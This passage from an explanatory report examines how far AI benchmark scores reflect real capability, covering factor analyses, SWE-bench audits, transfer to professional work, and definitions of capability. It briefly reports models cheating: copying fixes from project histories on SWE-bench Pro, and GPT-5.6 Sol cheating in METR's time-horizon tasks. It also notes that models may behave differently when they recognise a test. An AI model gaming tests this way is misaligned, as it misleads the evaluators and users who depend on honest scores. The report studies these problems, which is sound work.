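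General ability may also fail to cover skills that the usual benchmarks leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. The average over all three of the study's psychological tests, which also covered tracking hidden objects and adapting to changed rules, correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks. The picture puzzles may be an exception, but establishing that would take far more models.

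### Whether the general factor is shrinking

If developers are now specialising, a general factor estimated on older models could mislead us about new ones. Krakauer looked for such a change in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links the drop to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which do especially well on problems that need a long search.

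Four models are too few to support this. If four models' scores on four tests were unrelated, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because a few points always line up to some extent by chance. Even a real fall could have more mundane explanations. Models released within a few months of each other differ less in overall ability, which weakens every correlation between tests. The older benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, so more of the remaining differences were noise. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept all the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

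After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24 and that seven of them were negative. Krakauer took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but with five tests the method alone produces an average of about −0.25. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others.

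Scores in competition mathematics and graduate science were still correlated (0.59), as were those in school arithmetic and programming (0.53). These figures come from only 19 models, and Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional. The data are better evidence about the effect of time. Removing the trend in release dates lowered the first component's share of the variance on the five benchmarks from 90% to 77% and left all ten correlations positive, so the general improvement in newer models explains some of the general factor but apparently not most of it.

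### Why the correlations don't reveal what is inside a model

A correlation between benchmark scores does not by itself show that the benchmarks depend on a common ability. It describes differences between models, and many things that differ between models affect all their scores at once. Newer models, for example, tend to be larger, to have more and better training data, and to benefit from better methods. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to twelve because both increase with age.

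Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work for every new release. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

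In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise without any general ability if every test draws on many small ones. Suppose a model has 100 unrelated skills of equal importance, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but that factor would only summarize the 100 skills. A model that lost ten skills would do worse on most tests, by different amounts, without having lost any general ability.

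The samples also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Statistical methods treat models as separate individuals, like people in a psychological study, but many open models are modified or merged copies of a few originals. Developers may also check new models on the same well-known benchmarks and release only those without an obvious weakness, which would make scores on these benchmarks rise together among released models.

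Factor analysis also misses anything that doesn't vary between models. If every current model failed at some kind of task, scores on it wouldn't correlate with anything, and the general factor wouldn't reflect the failure. So a model with the highest general ability ever measured could still be unable to do something most people find easy.

People can still use these correlations to make predictions. Shoe size predicts vocabulary among children of different ages, and science scores will predict programming scores as long as developers keep improving both. The predictions become unreliable when the reason for the correlation goes away, such as when the children are all seven years old or a company trains a model for science alone.

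### Tests that would settle more

A stricter version of Zhu's prediction test would hide all four economic benchmarks at once, along with close relatives such as the hard programming test, and predict their scores from the academic benchmarks alone. Zhu acknowledges that hiding the whole group would be a sharper test but didn't do it. If a single average predicted these scores accurately, that would support using a general index for claims about economic work. If neither an average nor several factors predicted them well, economic tasks would need their own tests. Repeating the stricter test on models released within a few months of each other would remove most of the shared trend.

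Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. If models have one underlying general capability, the scores should follow it even when developers haven't prepared for the benchmark. But outsiders can't see a model's training data, so it is hard for them to tell what is unusual for that model. People also tend to notice new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the published ones may be a biased sample.

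Both tests still compare finished models. To learn whether abilities depend on one another, researchers would have to change one ability and measure the others. They could give five copies of the same model extra training, each in a different skill, such as programming, mathematics, science, law or translation, and train a sixth copy on the same amount of ordinary text as a control. Comparing each of the five copies with the control on all five skills would give 25 changes in score. If abilities were deeply general, training in any skill would raise all five scores. If their generality were contingent, only the score for the trained skill would rise. If training in mathematics raised the scores for science and programming but not law or translation, the model would have a few broad abilities.

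*AI Cartography* comes closest of these studies to showing a trade-off between two skills. Models trained to follow instructions did much better on a test of following them and tended to do worse on a test of reasoning about stories, after allowing for size and general ability. But people chose which models to train this way, and those models may have differed from the others beforehand. Comparing identical copies of a model, only one of which gets this training, would remove that doubt.

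## Whether scores carry over to unlike tasks

Even if scores on different tests rise and fall together across hundreds of models, a buyer with one model and one score still has to decide how far to trust that score on other work. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with results on progressively less similar tasks: new questions of the same kind, other tasks in the same field, and work that people do for a living. Scores generally become poorer guides as the tasks become less similar, but models often keep much the same ranking even when their percentages change.

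### New questions of the same kind

A model may do worse on new questions because it recalled some of the old answers from its training data. It may also depend on a question's wording and fail when someone rephrases the question.

Suppose again that 60 of the 200 science questions had leaked and that the model got all of them right, but only 90 of the other 140. An evaluator then rewords every question without changing its meaning. If the score on the leaked questions falls from 100% to 70% while the score on the others stays at 64%, the model had probably memorised the original wording. If both scores fall by about the same amount, the model is sensitive to wording in general. But a model that has memorised the answers may also answer the reworded questions correctly, so the evaluator also needs questions written after the model's training ended.

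Two 2024 studies tried these checks on school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of over a thousand new problems that matched the GSM8K benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K problems tended to drop further. The leading models hardly dropped. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic and found that scores generally fell when they changed the numbers in a problem. Scores fell by up to 65% when they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, they mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

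These results describe models from 2024, so the sizes of the drops don't apply to current ones. But they show that a model can solve new problems of a familiar kind and still make mistakes that few people would make. Scores often predict performance well on ordinary new questions. Saxon and colleagues note that results on one test predict results on similar tests of the same task so regularly that an exception can be evidence of contamination.

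OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company added two new cybersecurity tests for its current flagship model because of this problem. Astra's strong results on recently disclosed browser flaws suggest that its skill doesn't come entirely from remembering old flaws.

### Faulty tasks and memorised fixes in SWE-bench

Many claims about coding ability rest on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A model reads a bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI helped create this version of the benchmark, but in February 2026 it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and stopped reporting scores on it.

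OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests required details that a good fix didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so working fixes that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

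The audit found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it covered, but it covered only tasks that models often failed, where faults are likely to be most common. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI has estimated. The audit didn't cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so it can't show how often the tests accept bad fixes.

OpenAI also tested whether models had memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so its examples don't show how much memorisation raised any model's score.

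Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If the 82 faulty tasks are impossible, it has passed 400 of the 418 sound ones, or 96%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If 31 of our hypothetical model's 400 passes were on faulty tasks, it has passed only 369 of the sound ones, or 88%, and it may have memorised the fixes for some of those too.

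The faulty tasks weaken claims that rest on small differences between top scores. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit. That is a gain of 30 tasks, fewer than the number known to be faulty. Claims based on much larger differences are safer, because the known faulty tasks can account for at most 16 points, although contamination could add to that.

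OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. One review, in which AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

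The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is higher than a model could score if the broken tasks were all impossible to pass. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers listed tests that check too little as the main fault in about 69 tasks, which would explain some of these passes. For the other 36 or more, the model may have guessed what the hidden tests required or found the answer somewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing organisation Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

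### Other tasks in the same field

Despite these faults, the older benchmark did predict which models would lead on the newer one. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper in which Scale AI introduced the newer test, reports that the same four models led on both, though their scores were considerably lower on Pro.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found a similar pattern on two benchmarks in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal:

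| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 62.3% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 21.6% |

The models rank in the same order on both, but the two small models lost about twice as many points as GLM-5.2. If Tmax-9B had dropped by 10.5 points, as GLM-5.2 did, it would have scored 45% instead of 31.5%. The small models could also solve more tasks than their single-attempt scores suggest. With 32 attempts at each task, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once, almost matching GLM-5.2's result from one attempt, though the extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked.

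Success can also carry over to another programming language. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on real tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites in Ruby. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, and Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. These results are useful evidence that leading models' coding skill isn't confined to Python, but 21 tasks are too few to separate models whose scores are close.

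Developers train these leading models on a wide range of material. Other models receive extra training aimed at one benchmark, and their scores may carry over less well. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), using seven openly available models that other developers had trained on examples of solving SWE-bench-style tasks. They compared each model with the one it was built from, so differences in size couldn't explain the results.

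They built three kinds of task from Django, the Python project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified. Each task concerned a method, a named block of code that does one job. The model had to write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. There were 359 test examples, and a repair or new method counted as correct if it passed Django's own tests. As a more distant comparison, the researchers used 341 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points:

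| Model after extra training | SWE-bench | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
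| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but 18 of the 28 other scores fell. Scores fell most for OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, which sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Among the other models, 11 scores fell and 9 rose. Each model had one attempt per task, so many of the small changes could be due to chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the training didn't help with other tasks than that it made models worse at them.

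Writing methods is a possible exception, since six of the seven models improved at it, but by less than 5 points. Repair got worse in six of the seven, which is odd because SWE-bench is also about repairing code. The decline may be because SWE-bench training teaches a model to explore files, run commands and try again, whereas Shibaev and colleagues gave each model one file and no tools, and allowed only one reply. Their tests might have shown more transfer if the models could have worked the way they were trained to.

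The researchers then trained copies of two Qwen models on one Django task each. All six copies improved at the task they had practised, by 5 to 23 points. Their scores on the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench fell in 13 of 18 cases. Because the copies of each model started identical, this is more direct evidence than correlations between finished models, but it covers only light training of fairly small models.

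One difference in the same study did carry over across tasks. Before any extra training, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder beat the 7-billion version on all five tests, including writing methods (64% to 53%) and repair (47% to 18%). But Qwen3, a newer 32-billion-parameter model, beat the larger Qwen2.5-Coder on SWE-bench (23% to 7%) and did much worse than it at completing methods (43.5% to 60.2%). Shibaev and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are good at detecting large differences in capability but unreliable for choosing between models with similar scores.

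### Code that maintainers would accept

Passing tests isn't enough to get a fix into a real project. The project's maintainers, who decide what to merge into its code, also care whether the fix follows their conventions and will be easy to work with later. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

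The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

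The adjustment is rough because it depends on few human fixes. Of the 47, 32 were accepted, which gives a 95% interval for the acceptance rate of about 54% to 80%. A merge rate of 34% could therefore correspond to an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Without the adjustment, the average gap between benchmark score and merge rate is 35 points.

Some rejected fixes worked but were untidy, and better instructions might prevent that. Others broke something else or failed to solve the reported problem, so the tests had passed incorrect fixes. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a fix after the maintainers' comments.

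OpenAI's audit looked mainly for tests that reject good fixes. METR also checked for these, by showing maintainers 31 fixes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. Only one task had tests that rejected a fix the maintainers would have accepted. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because a model can write a bad fix for a task whose tests are faulty. But it suggests that repairing the tests would turn fewer failures into successes than the number of faulty tasks implies, although 27 tasks are too few to be sure.

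In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released FrontierCode, a similar benchmark that covers newer models and tests whether maintainers would merge their code. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest subset with 13.4%. There was still plenty of work the model couldn't do to a maintainer's standard, but we can't infer from a score on the hardest tasks how often maintainers would reject its everyday fixes.

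### Paid professional tasks

Other benchmarks try to measure professional work directly. OpenAI's GDPval has experts compare a model's work with a professional's. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that GDPval covered 44 occupations at its launch in September 2025 and compared results on 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or drawing in 47% of tasks. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

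Results are very different on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* estimates that the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. A project counts as automated only if human judges consider the result at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. GPT-5.2 automated 2.5% of the projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the rates in 2026 were 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

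These rates have risen quickly, but better models may not be the only reason. The newest models also ran in stronger harnesses, which allowed up to 24 hours per project and had a second agent criticise the work until that agent approved it or the money ran out.

GPT-5.2 could match professionals on most GDPval tasks but on hardly any freelance projects because the two benchmarks contain different work. Many of the freelance projects require graphics or audio software, which current agents use badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 made the picture separately with an image generator.

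Project length explains much less. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and if anything did slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons from these results. A time horizon from METR's suite can't predict which freelance projects a model will complete.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%, then applied it to two newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A grader that is accurate for one generation of models can be far too generous to the next, and evaluators will notice this only if they recheck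 it against people.

The best models do better on *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of 122 professional tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a pass rate of 45.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of four tasks. Gemini's score on the same tasks was 77.4%, which appears to include partial credit. A client who can use only finished work would care about the pass rate.

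Each of these percentages depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, so none is the share of paid work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

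### Beginners in a laboratory

A biology benchmark measures what a model writes. A beginner who uses the model in a laboratory also has to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' strong benchmark results translated into practical help. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

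Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with language models was about 0.8 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made success nearly three times as likely or much less likely. The study would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

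The group that used language models had a higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks, most noticeably in growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it doesn't show whether the novices asked poor questions, got poor answers or failed to carry out good ones. Much more capable models have come out since, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with them.

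### When a score carries over

How well a score predicts performance on other tasks depends on how the model achieved it. The larger Qwen model did better on every coding test, whereas training aimed at SWE-bench raised SWE-bench scores by up to 33 points but did little to improve other work on the same code. A gain is therefore stronger evidence of broader ability if the developer wasn't trying to improve that benchmark, or if the gain appears on tests the developer didn't know about.

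Keeping the subject the same doesn't guarantee that scores will carry over either. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed automated tests for the same bugs. Scores also carry over less well when the real task includes something the test left out, such as operating graphics software or handling cells. Evaluators can account for some of these differences by rating what each task demands, as Zhou and colleagues did to predict answers on unfamiliar benchmarks, but only if the ratings include the demand that causes the problem.

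A laboratory choosing between the science model that scored 75% and one that scored 55% can reasonably expect the first to be better at other science questions, unless that model's developer trained it on similar exams. The 75% is a poor estimate of what share of faulty protocols the model would catch. The laboratory would learn more by testing the model on 50 of its own protocols with known faults. If the model caught 40 of the faults, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 89%. That interval is wide, but it would apply to the work the laboratory wants done.

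## Whether a score shows what a model can do

If the science model catches 40 of the laboratory's 50 faulty protocols, its score of 80% at least comes from the right kind of work. The laboratory's staff could still disagree about whether the model can check protocols. One may care what it does when someone pastes in a protocol and asks for comments, another what it could do with careful instructions and more time, and a third whether it would catch the same faults every time. Many disputes among AI researchers about whether a model "can" do something similarly come from using the word in different senses.

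### One pass rate, different claims

A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts at a task has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That model can do the job for an attacker who needs to break into one computer and can see when the attack has worked. A model that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. A pharmacy that let it check ten prescriptions without supervision should expect at least one mistake about two times out of three.

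These sums assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it could hide very different patterns. Here are two models that both average 75% on the 200 science questions:

| | Always gets the same 150 right | Always gets 100 right, even chance on the other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 75% |
| Right at least once in ten attempts | 75% | almost 100% |
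| Right in all ten attempts | 75% | 50% |

The figure of almost 100% is useful only to someone who can tell which answers are right. A program that guessed at random among the four options would also get about 94% of the questions right at least once if it had ten attempts at each.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on how training changes reasoning, defines capability separately for each task, by the model's chance of solving it. A model cannot do tasks where that chance is close to zero, and can do tasks where it is above a chosen level. In between, a success may be a lucky guess. The definition is clear, but it leaves the evaluator to choose the level. The second model in the table counts as able to answer all 200 questions if the level is 40%, but only 100 of them if it is 90%.

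### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals face a similar problem, because their subjects often can't show what they know. They therefore separate what a subject knows, its competence, from what it does, its performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends that AI researchers do the same. In one example, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float in the air than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that infants expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they may drop their favourite toys because of poor motor control rather than because they don't know the toys will fall.

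Removing an obstacle can also make a failure better evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

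Firestone applies the same reasoning to programs that classify images. Some of them confidently labelled patterns of noise as a "crossword puzzle", which no person would do, but the programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People given the same restriction agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. By contrast, Firestone found no superficial obstacle to explain why nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape was inside another. Today's models are very different from these networks, but evaluators can still remove a suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away.

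*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This avoids the objection that a language model can't have competence because it doesn't know anything, but people can still disagree about which conditions are ideal. One dispute concerns puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Language models did about as well as people, then did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Whether the test should allow code depends on whether counting is part of the ability being tested, and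 running the same puzzles more times can't settle that.

### Success when the model is trying

A sleeping pianist isn't playing the piano but can still play it. Philosophers have long explained this by saying that someone who would succeed if they tried has the ability. A newer version of this account treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that the newer version inherits some of the older one's problems.

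Other philosophers have adapted the idea to language models. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. They count a model as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at that task, and they don't assume that models have intentions. Evaluators can test this by changing the question. If a model is trying to work out the acidity of a solution, its answer should change when the concentration changes and stay the same when someone rewords the question. A model that always picks option C won't change its answer when the concentration changes, and one that has memorised the answer key may not either.

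The evaluator then calculates the success rate from genuine attempts only. Suppose the science model's 50 wrong answers include 20 refusals to discuss toxic chemicals, and its 150 right answers include 30 that it still gives after someone changes the question to make those answers wrong. Excluding both groups leaves 150 genuine attempts, of which 120 are right, so the model's success rate when it tries is 80%.

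On this account, training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it try them less often, but it may still do as well when it tries, and a cleverly worded prompt can often get it to try. The account also suggests that a fair way to compare models is to give each one the prompts that suit it best. Prompts that contain the answer don't count, because a model that copies the answer isn't attempting the question.

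The notion of trying is the weakest part of the account. In translation, almost any change to the text should change the output, so an evaluator has few harmless changes to test with. Two quite different processes inside a model might also respond the same way to every change. The philosophers who propose the account accept that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model to learn what it is doing.

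A different difficulty arises if a model never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to write malware, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem odd to say that it can write malware. The same problem comes up with people, such as someone too frightened of spiders to try to pick one up. Evaluators can't test every prompt, so they can rarely be sure that a model would never try. When they are looking for dangers, it is sensible to treat refusals as weak evidence of inability. A laboratory choosing a model for everyday use has reason to count refusals as failures, because they leave the work undone whatever the reason.

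### Capability as a pattern of success and failure

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also treat capabilities as dispositions, but without relying on the idea of trying. They compare a capability to the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile even if nobody hits it, and we measure its fragility by finding how much force breaks it. Likewise, a model's capability is how its chance of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. They distinguish this from a propensity, which is how a model's behaviour changes with incentives, such as a user's insistence or signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. A refusal to discuss toxins would then be evidence about propensity, whereas a wrong answer about a reaction would be evidence about capability.

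On this view, neither an average score nor the worst behaviour testers can provoke measures a disposition. Voudouris and colleagues imagine people without a thermometer who test a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five of the eight respond, so they report the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually get a higher figure, but the figure also depends on which indicators they chose.

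For arithmetic, they propose varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, then recording how the success rate changes. The evaluator could report the whole pattern or the largest number of steps at which the model nearly always succeeds. The attacker and the pharmacy could each use such a result to look up the success rate they need.

The approach depends on knowing what makes a task hard for a model, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of this. It is easy to count the steps in a sum, but nobody knows the equivalent measure for a question about cell biology. The same gap affects their proposal to assess dangerous capabilities by testing models on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, because the extrapolation assumes that both kinds of task are hard for the same reasons.

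### Measuring reliability

Someone who wants a model to work every time needs to know more than how often it succeeds. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how researchers measured this in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They borrowed ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four parts:

| Part | Question | What the researchers measured |
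|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Results, steps taken and resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Effects of faults, altered data formats and reworded prompts |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence compared with actual success |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Broken rules and the harm they would do |

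Agents given the same task five times under identical conditions often got different results. They tended to cope well with real faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. Most couldn't tell which tasks they would get right. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

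The comment describes these findings in words, without scores for each model, so it doesn't show how far reliability lags behind. The measures also need careful interpretation, because an agent that fails every task every time counts as perfectly consistent. Faulty answer keys distort the measures too, by making an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent, so some of the apparent unreliability had come from the test.

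Researchers at Princeton University suggest that evaluators say whether a person will check the model's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough as an assistant but not good enough to work alone. Its usefulness as an assistant also depends on how easy its mistakes are to spot, since checking takes time.

### How test conditions change the score

Test conditions can change a score enormously even when the model stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave the model Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set and changed only the maximum length of its answers, measured in tokens:

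| Token limit | Correct | Answers cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The eight-token limit stopped the model before it could finish its working. A limit that suits one setting may also be far too low for another. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode with a 256-token limit, the model used every token on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

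A score also depends on the rule for finding the answer in the model's text. Verma saved one set of answers and marked it with three different rules. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%, searching for a number after a particular marker gave 87.87%, and searching for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. Verma also cites a 2026 survey in which one model's score on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for running the benchmark.

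Evaluators can fix most of these problems once they notice them. Verma recommends raising the token limit until almost no answers are truncated and the score levels off. It is harder to decide what to do when a harness gives the model help that other harnesses don't. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, the same day, 99.9% on a second harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps available as it works.

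Both scores are informative. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives none of them special help. The higher score shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's features, which matters more to people who will use those features or who worry about what the model could do at its best.

### When a score is too low or too high

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training or more computation. When elicitation is weak, a score is at most a lower bound on what the model can do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With little computation the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer,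 "glow sticks". The first answer showed only that the model hadn't had enough computation. A model may also recognise a test and perform differently than it would in ordinary use.

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the successes are genuine. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated.

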